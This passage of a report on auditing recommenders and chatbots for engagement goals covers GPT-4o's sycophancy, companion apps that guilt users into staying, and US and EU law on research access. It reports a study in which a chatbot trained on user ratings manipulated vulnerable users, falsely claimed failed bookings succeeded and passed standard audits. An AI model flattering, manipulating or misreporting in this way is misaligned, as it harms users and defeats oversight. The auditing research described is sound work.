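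Evidence from outside the experiment can make some of these explanations less likely. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study of the ranking algorithm that Twitter introduced in 2016, which found that it already favoured right-wing content. Musk bought the company years later, so his preferences cannot fully explain the tilt, though they could have added to it. For Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues relay claims by some employees, drawn from internal documents and interviews, that the company withdrew its emergency safeguards for the sake of growth. If true, these claims are stronger evidence about Facebook's objective than the three-month experiment is.

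Experiments on people can still measure how much a post changes someone's later use of the platform, which an auditor needs to know to estimate a discount factor. The browser extension could in principle do this by adding or removing one kind of post at random and counting return visits, but existing data show that it would be hard. Piccardi and colleagues moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day lower in people's feeds for a week. Those people opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 for the controls, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of a single post would be far smaller.

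## Chatbots: flattery in GPT-4o and companion apps that delay goodbyes

A feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so an auditor can look for signs of an objective in the wording. In two cases, the wording suggested an effort to keep people talking. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it had started flattering them. Later that year, researchers reported that several companion apps, which offer simulated friends or partners, often object when a user says goodbye. OpenAI published an account of the first case, so we can compare what users inferred with what the company knew.

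### What users noticed in April 2025

On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user posted a screenshot in which GPT-4o appeared to praise someone who had stopped taking their medication, but according to Techyes, an editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured answer.

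Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single reply proves little. If GPT-4o endorsed a bad idea 30% of the time, about seven in ten people who tried once to reproduce a screenshot would fail. Similar complaints from many users within a few days were better evidence that something had changed, but they did not show what. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions one suspected cause, a change in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation). OpenAI's explanation was mainly about training.

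### What only OpenAI could confirm

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery.

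Suppose a candid reply to a business plan earns 0.8 from the primary signal and has a 30% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply earns 0.6 and has a 70% chance. If a thumbs-up is worth w, the expected totals are 0.8 + 0.3w and 0.6 + 0.7w, so the flattering reply scores higher when w exceeds 0.5. Neither total includes anything that happens after the rating, so training can favour flattery even with a discount factor of 0. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

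Users could not have seen the new signal, its weight or the pre-launch tests. OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

### Was short-term feedback enough?

Short-term feedback could have produced the flattery, but it may not fully explain why OpenAI released that version. Drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers created many versions of the update, picked a handful that did well on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested them on users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible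 for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance metrics.

This is the kind of outer loop described earlier for feeds. A thumbs-up rates only one exchange, while a launch test that counts daily returns also rewards whatever brings people back the next day. It is unclear how much the return visits mattered, because HH might have won on users' preferences alone. In its account, OpenAI attributes the launch to "positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and does not mention return rates.

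The thumbs signal added in April can't be the whole explanation either, because OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their preferences despite warnings from some staff. These comparisons also reward only the current response.

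As a remedy, OpenAI planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it added that it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and did not measure success by time spent. A longer horizon should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if return visits became a training reward, training would also favour replies that made people dependent on the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues identified the same incentive in recommenders.

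The clearest evidence of a longer-run aim came from inside OpenAI. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT sent employees a link to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general sought more internal records, subpoenaing OpenAI for documents on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

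### Training on simulated users

About five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in therapy conversations with users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through.

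Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply and a rating, so planning could not have contributed. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks in its first reply, which led to higher ratings one exchange later. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it shows that training can reward a chatbot for influencing what a user does next.

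Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest properly. An auditor who tested 50 randomly chosen personas would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Vulnerable users were easy to identify in the experiment because their background information suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. An assistant that remembers past conversations might have similar information about real users.

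### Two hundred goodbyes to each companion app

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp ended 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They used new accounts or fresh chats to keep earlier conversations from affecting the reply. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it tried to make the user feel guilty.

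The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the share to 31%. The 1,200 farewells were scripted, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". In logs from three other sets of chatbot users, between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations contained a farewell, so most conversations with these apps may not include one.

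The researchers also ran experiments on what these replies do. In one, 1,161 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received a randomly assigned reply. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The first column of figures comes from the audit and the other two from the experiments:

| Reply to a farewell | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
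|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something more to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Tries to restrain the user | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Presses the user to respond | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Implies that leaving would hurt the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. A hint that there was something more to say held them for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 for a neutral goodbye. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In three quarters of the 250 reviewed conversations where people wrote back, they repeated that they were leaving.

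These effects lasted minutes. Participants had been told to say goodbye, and they could stay for at most ten more minutes afterward. The researchers did not measure whether anyone came back the next day.

### Planning, imitation or instruction

A system that optimized only for messages in the current session would use any of these tactics over a neutral goodbye. One that was good at retaining users for months should favour hints, which kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, and avoid restraint and guilt-inducing appeals to the companion's feelings. But in the apps, hints made up 15.5% of the manipulative replies, while appeals to the companion's feelings made up 21.1% and attempts at restraint 13.4%. This is only modest evidence against successful long-horizon optimization, because what people say about a fictional app may not predict what attached users do.

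The replies could also be imitation, since language models learn from human writing, in which friends and lovers often protest at being left. One reply in the audit narrated grabbing the user by the arm, as characters do in online role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters. Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users, and one written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye even if the company never asked for it. If clingy characters also keep people talking longer and an app promotes its most-used characters, auditors will find more clingy ones even if no model was trained to cling.

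Companies could also instruct their companions to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues interpret Flourish's result as evidence that design intent matters. The result shows that a companion app can avoid these replies, but Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways, including its focus on mental health and its lack of paid extras. Advertising does not explain the pattern either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but two of them had the highest shares and the third had the lowest apart from Flourish.

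De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimization, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning caused the replies. Their audit does show that the replies did not depend on a long relationship, because they appeared after four exchanges with a new user.

### What repeated prompts can and cannot test

An auditor can write much of the situation a chatbot responds to, then send the same conversation to 200 new accounts and count the replies, whereas on a feed the same situation rarely appears twice. With 200 accounts, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Chai's 13.5% and seven for PolyBuzz's 59%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The auditor can also change one sentence and rerun the test. An auditor can therefore estimate choice probabilities much better for a chatbot than for a feed, though the same probabilities would still fit many discount factors.

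Memory makes it harder to repeat a test exactly. ChatGPT can draw on some earlier conversations and mirror a person's tone, according to the Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. An auditor can use new accounts so that earlier conversations don't affect the test, but this excludes the long relationships in which an effort to bring someone back would matter most. The auditor could instead build up a history over several weeks, but the first test would become part of that history and could affect the second.

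A test made of single prompts would miss weaknesses that appear only over a long conversation. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

The system can also change during an audit. OpenAI did not proactively announce the details of the April 2025 update. It changed the system prompt late on the Sunday, and on the Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who spread one set of prompts from Saturday to Tuesday would have averaged results from three systems. Even on the same day, two accounts can get different behavior. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, only some paying users on the web got enhanced personalization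 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Old results are hard to check because models are withdrawn. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the April 2025 version had been gone since the rollback.

A model might also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and it could recognize one that consists of four casual exchanges and a stock farewell. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained would have passed many audits without recognizing them as tests, because they behaved properly with users who showed no sign of vulnerability.

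Real conversations avoid the problem of artificial scripts. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online since May 2023 and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims. Posted conversations are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common such claims are.

Donated chat logs from a representative panel could give a rate, but the panel would have to be large. OpenAI estimated from its own records that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so a panel of 1,000 would include only one or two such users. Logs also leave cause and effect unclear. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use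 may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

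## United States law: terms of service, computer-crime statutes and lawsuits

Many of the audits described so far involved acts that platforms' terms of service commonly forbid, such as opening accounts for invented people or collecting posts with a program. In the United States, a platform can sue a researcher who breaks its terms for breach of contract. For years, researchers also feared prosecution under a federal law against hacking.

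### When breaking a website's rules might be a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A basic first offence can bring up to a year in prison, and an aggravated one up to five. Companies can also sue under the act if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year.

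The act does not define "authorization". If a website's terms determine who is authorized, a researcher who gives a false age could be committing a crime by logging in, even if they then use the account only as any viewer might. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the Justice Department's position that knowingly breaking some terms of service could be a crime.

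The case began in 2016, when academics who wanted to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination sued before starting their research. They planned to give the sites false information, and argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech. The 2018 opinion suggested that the CFAA did not cover scraping (the automated collection of data from a website) but did cover fake accounts. Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the same court held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. According to *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court then dismissed the suit as moot without deciding the free-speech question.

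This ruling concerned only criminal liability, so a platform can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) also points out that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. Researchers sometimes overstate the ruling. For example, a footnote in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes it as having allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service.

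The Supreme Court narrowed the act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Misusing information they have permission to see is not enough. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had urged the Court not to apply the act to violations of terms of service, partly because such terms discourage people from testing websites for discrimination. But the Court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

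In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and sold the predictions to employers. In April 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a preliminary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The court found serious doubt that access to pages open to everyone could ever be "without authorization". It did not settle the question at that early stage, though the headline of Techdirt's April 2022 report suggests a firmer result. But in November 2022 a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through contractors who opened false accounts. The case ended a month later in a settlement that included a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

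In 2022, the Justice Department also told prosecutors that using a pseudonym on a social network, or a fictional account on a hiring site, is not enough on its own to justify charges. The department can change this policy without new legislation.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

A platform can stop an audit without going to court, as Facebook did in its dispute with researchers at New York University. In September 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues released a browser extension, Ad Observer, which thousands of volunteers installed. It copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanations of why it had chosen those people, and sent both to the Ad Observatory project. Facebook's own public library of political advertisements left out much of this targeting information.

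On 16 October, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop collecting data and delete what they had. They refused. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the data feed from Facebook's advertisement library and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts.

Facebook accused the researchers of scraping and said the extension collected data about people who had not installed it. It also said it was acting in line with a 2019 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names already appear on their advertisements. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had recommended the extension after reviewing its code. Two days after the bans, a senior official at the Commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's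 chief executive, that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then acknowledged that the order had not required the bans, but did not lift them.

No court ruled on the dispute. The extension could keep running because it worked inside volunteers' browsers and did not need the researchers' accounts. A study that needed them would have ended that day. A study of effects over many months also gives a platform more time to object.

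### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports critical of how the company handled hate speech and misinformation. For one report, CCDH had scraped posts from ten accounts that X had reinstated. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X argued that the scraping broke its terms of service and that the research cost it millions of dollars when advertisers left. X also sued under the CFAA, as Nayar explains in a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. That claim accused CCDH of using a login belonging to another nonprofit, the European Climate Foundation, to access Brandwatch, a service that analyses social media posts.

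A federal judge dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024. X's contract claim failed because the losses X described came from advertisers' reactions to CCDH's reports, not from the scraping. Its hacking claim failed because X had not described any harm to its computers or data. The judge also applied a California law that allows early dismissal of suits aimed at speech on public issues. Gurakar, also writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the decision a win for the transparency of social media companies.

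X appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court had not ruled by early December, more than three years after X sued.

Even a complete victory for CCDH might leave researchers at legal risk. The 2024 decision did not find that the scraping complied with X's terms, so a platform could sue again and claim a different kind of loss, such as the cost of serving pages to bots. Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reports that a court dismissed another of X's scraping suits in May 2024, partly on copyright grounds. The defendant in that case, Bright Data, sells scraped data and could afford a long case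 more easily than most university teams.

### How the risk depends on the method

| Method | Main legal risks in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Breach of contract, for false identities and automation; a hacking claim if the accounts get past a technical barrier |
| Browser extensions | Breach of contract, for automated collection; privacy complaints about people who appear in a volunteer's feed |
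| Data donations | Privacy claims by donors, or by other people named in their files |

Under *Sandvig* or *Van Buren*, little of what a sock puppet does when it opens an ordinary account and watches videos would count as hacking. Kaplan and colleagues' method of copying TikTok accounts is a harder case because it relied on signing messages with the app's own security function. A platform could argue that the signature is a technical barrier, and none of the rulings above settles whether the platform would be right.

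An extension has its user's permission, but it may also process posts by people who haven't given theirs. Piccardi and colleagues' extension, for example, processed posts by people who had not joined the study. Facebook objected to Ad Observer on similar grounds. The Ad Observer researchers could answer that those other people were advertisers, but researchers studying ordinary posts can't.

When users donate their data, researchers need no account on the platform and send it no automated requests, so the platform has little basis for a contract claim against them. The researchers are still responsible for the donated files, which may contain messages from the donor's friends or reveal the donor's health or politics. Removing private messages on the donor's device, as Zannettou and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

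### Proposals for a research safe harbour

In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add a safe harbour to its terms of service. It would have protected journalists and researchers from liability for using temporary accounts or automated collection, provided that they protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt the proposal.

The main proposal in Congress is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first introduced in 2021. Early versions would have protected researchers and journalists who scraped public data, accepted donated data or used research accounts, if they met privacy conditions. They would also have required platforms to give vetted researchers access to internal data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced the bill. It had not become law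 by late 2026.

Researchers have meanwhile come to rely more on legally risky methods. Boutopoulou notes that X withdrew free access to its research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. A safe harbour would let researchers run larger and longer audits with less fear of being sued, but it would not give them ranking scores or the results of a company's past experiments.

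### What lawsuits over harm to young users revealed

Courts have also forced companies to disclose records that no outside audit could obtain. In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over harm to young people. Many of the suits are grouped before two California judges, one in state court in Los Angeles and one in federal court in Oakland.

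Discovery is slow, and much of what it produces stays sealed. At a hearing in October 2025, the Los Angeles judge let lawyers show some internal documents in open court for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Late that year, a brief citing still-sealed documents in the federal case became public, The Markup (2026) reports. Plaintiffs can also lose their claims. A California appeals court has since refused to revive those of four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

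The first Los Angeles trial opened in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) explains that her lawyers argued the apps were defective products, which helped them avoid Section 230, a law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. The jury found Meta and Google liable, and KGM received $6 million in total, according to Fortune (2026).

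Several documents set out goals for the time people spent on Meta's apps. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg gave his goal for the next year as a 12% increase in that time. A 2016 email, which became an exhibit in the Oakland case, described the overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, lists another document, which said Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017.

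Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram employees did not have goals for increasing time spent. In court he said the company once had such goals but had deliberately moved away from them to focus on usefulness (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The plaintiff's lawyer then produced a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram. According to KQ2, average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had also written that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg described time spent as a proxy for how Instagram was doing against its competitors.

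The milestones amount to 15% growth over three years, or nearly 5% a year. Daily Journal reports that Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's interpretation of them. A target of 46 minutes, unlike a forecast of the same figure, gives teams a reason to launch one change over another.

None of the time goals requires a long planning horizon. A myopic ranker that increased every evening's viewing by 12% would meet Zuckerberg's 2016 goal without optimizing for the next day. The year in the goal is the period over which managers measured success.

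Documents about children's return visits come closer to showing a long-run aim. According to a 2020 document described by Michigan Public, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. A 2018 document said that to "win big with teens", the company had to "bring them in as tweens". It proposed effort now for a benefit years later. Even the longest audit described earlier could not have uncovered such a plan, and if the company had pursued it through marketing or sign-up rules, it would not have appeared in users' feeds.

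Meta's defence also appealed to the company's long-term interests. Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product that gave them bad experiences, and Mosseri testified that profiting at the expense of people's well-being would be bad for the company over time. Both sides described a company that plans years ahead, but they disagreed about whether it would keep users by serving them well or by forming habits early. Carroll and colleagues found the same ambiguity in training for long-run engagement.

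These records are much better evidence of what Meta's managers wanted than anything an outsider could infer from a feed, but they are weaker evidence of what its rankers compute. They describe what Cunningham and colleagues call company and team goals, not the ranking function, as does the leaked TikTok document. Lawyers also chose the exhibits to win a case. Zuckerberg said he could not remember the context of one email, about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, because the email was more than ten years old.

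### Meta's settlement with the states

The Oakland trial in four states' lawsuit against Meta began on 18 August 2026. On 26 August Meta agreed to settle, as CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reports, so the trial ended without a verdict on what the documents showed.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes proposed terms that required court approval. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. They could also choose a feed without personalization. An independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" would oversee compliance and could take concerns to the attorneys general. The announcement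 does not say that the auditor would publish its findings or examine what the feeds optimize.

The daily limit could help outside researchers too. Suppose two teenagers are equally likely to enjoy a video, but one has ten minutes left before the limit and the other has ninety. A ranker that optimizes only for the current video would treat them alike. One that optimizes for the rest of the evening might not, because the first teenager has less viewing left to influence. This resembles the Medicare example, in which patients faced the same price today but different prices later. Researchers would still have to show that the teenagers were equally interested, which is doubtful when one has already been watching for 110 minutes. The test could also only detect planning over an evening, not over months.

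## European and British law: rights to data and their limits

Meta's internal goals became public in the United States because lawsuits forced the company to hand over documents. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers ask for internal data without suing. It has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had designated about 25 by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

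### What platforms must explain and publish

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most in choosing what to suggest and give reasons for their relative importance.

Suppose a feed rewards predicted follows as a proxy for return visits. Under a strict reading, the duty to give reasons would cover that purpose, which is what an auditor most wants to know. But the company could instead write, truthfully, that follows matter because they show what interests the user, and not mention return visits. Article 27 doesn't require companies to publish weights, discount factors or the period over which they measure success.

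Article 34 also requires the largest services to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their design creates, including the design of their recommenders. These risks include harm to minors, elections, public health and people's mental well-being. The assessment must cover foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a company would find it hard to justify looking only at single sessions. Article 35 requires the services to take reasonable and effective measures against these risks.

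Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit at the company's expense. The auditor can demand all relevant data, visit the premises and question staff. The audit also covers Article 27, so an auditor should object on finding that predicted return visits strongly influence a feed but are missing from the company's stated parameters. Auditors sometimes reject a company's case. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

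Companies must publish the risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. They can remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators get the complete ones. Scott and Jahangir identified four topics that recurred in the 2026 filings of 12 services: age checks, generative AI, scams and the Commission's guidelines on minors. None of the four is about what a recommender maximizes. Some companies had not yet published their 2026 reports at the start of December.

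### Public data

Article 40(12) gives researchers access to data that anyone can see on a large platform, in real time where that is technically possible. Academics and staff of nonprofit organisations both qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks in the EU.

Public data cannot show what a particular person's feed contained, but researchers can use it to correct some errors in other methods. For example, recording a video's popularity when it appeared would avoid the problem Masood and colleagues had with figures collected months later.

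### Applying for internal data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lays down the detailed procedure, which took effect on 29 October 2025. An application goes through these steps:

1. **The researchers apply.** They use an online portal and must belong to a research organisation, such as a university. They describe the data they want, explain why they need it, disclose their funding, set out how they will protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
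2. **A national regulator decides.** Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, which makes an initial assessment, but the final decision belongs to the coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. The coordinator has 80 working days to send the company a "reasoned request" or tell the researchers why it will not. It can take longer in justified cases.
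3. **The company can ask for changes.** It has 15 days to do so, on one of two grounds: it doesn't have access to the data, or providing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information. It must propose an alternative. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
4. **The company can ask for mediation.** It has five working days to make this request and must pay the costs. The coordinator can decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and up to 40 more to finish. The coordinator's earlier decision stands if they fail to agree.
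5. **The company provides access.** It must do so by the date in the request and supply whatever documentation the researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes.

If every stage took its full time without an extension, the deadline for providing the data would fall about 33 weeks after the procedure began. X revised its ranking weights in much less time. A researcher therefore needs to request records covering a past period, because the system that prompted the application may no longer be running when access begins.

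### Which records would reveal a planning horizon

The most direct evidence would be the definition of what the ranking model learns to predict. If engineers trained it to predict a like during the current visit, that part of the score is myopic. If they trained it to predict whether a user returns within 28 days, the training data includes a 28-day horizon, as Spotify's includes a 60-day one.

Experiment results could reveal the company's horizon even when the ranker has none. Suppose two proposed changes each reduced viewing by 1% in the first week. The company launched one, which raised viewing by 0.5% two months later, and dropped the other, which raised it by 0.2%. Let w be the weight managers gave to a percentage point of later viewing, relative to a point in the first week. The launch implies that −1 + 0.5w > 0, and the rejection implies that −1 + 0.2w < 0, so w lies between 2 and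 5. It can exceed 1 because a lasting gain continues for many weeks. Managers who considered only the first week would have dropped both changes.

This calculation assumes that nothing else affected the decisions. The second change might have failed because it was expensive to run, so a researcher would also need the managers' notes explaining their choices.

Members of a long-term holdout group go without new features for months. The group's results would show which lasting effects the company knew about, but not that it had sought them.

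The delegated regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, and it does not present them as a complete list:

| Record | What it could show | Position under the delegated regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of training targets and rewards | Whether the software optimizes for anything after the current visit | Not named, but "data related to content recommendations" might include them |
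| Results of experiments | What a change did to viewing now and later | Named, as "the results of A/B tests" |
| Reasons for launching or rejecting a change | Which later effects managers wanted | Not named |
| Long-term holdout groups | What months of changes did to users | Not named; the nearest example covers tests of features before deployment |
| Scores of items shown and passed over | Whether the ranker gave up engagement now for something later | Not named, but probably data related to recommendations |

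All of these requests would also have to serve research on systemic risks. A study of whether tuning a feed for return visits harms teenagers' sleep or mood could qualify, but curiosity about the feed's discount factor is not enough. The data must also be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. A request for every experiment TikTok has run since 2023 would probably not meet those conditions. A request for all tests of the weight on predicted follows in teenagers' feeds over two years would have a better chance.

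### Trade secrets and the meaning of "data"

A company's ranking objective could easily qualify as a trade secret, but the company cannot refuse a request merely by calling it one. The coordinator must consider whether the company has substantiated the harm it claims, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether the conditions of access would prevent it. The regulation's preamble states that commercial considerations are not grounds for automatic refusal, though they can justify changing how researchers get the data.

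The coordinator could, for instance, require researchers to work in a secure environment that records everything they do, or to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such conditions may conflict with the duty to publish. A researcher might see that a model rewards returns within 28 days and be allowed to publish the effect on users but not the 28-day window. The regulation has no specific rule on how much of an objective researchers may reveal in their results.

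The other ground for an amendment, that the company doesn't have the data, may be a bigger obstacle. A feed might score thousands of candidates every time somebody opens the app and discard the scores within seconds. The coordinator can check whether the data exist, but a researcher cannot obtain a holdout study that the company never ran.

Companies also disagree about what they should have to provide. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building software to record something they do not already log. The analysis drew on ten submissions to the Commission's consultation, covering 15 of the 25 designated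 services.

Amazon and Booking.com's definition would exclude much of the evidence about horizons. The weights in a ranking formula are numbers, but the instruction to reward returning users may exist only in a design document, and the reasons for launching a change only in a memo. However, the regulation's examples include logs of changes to moderation systems, and companies must supply documentation explaining the data they provide. Researchers could use these provisions to argue for access to design documents, at least as an explanation of the numbers.

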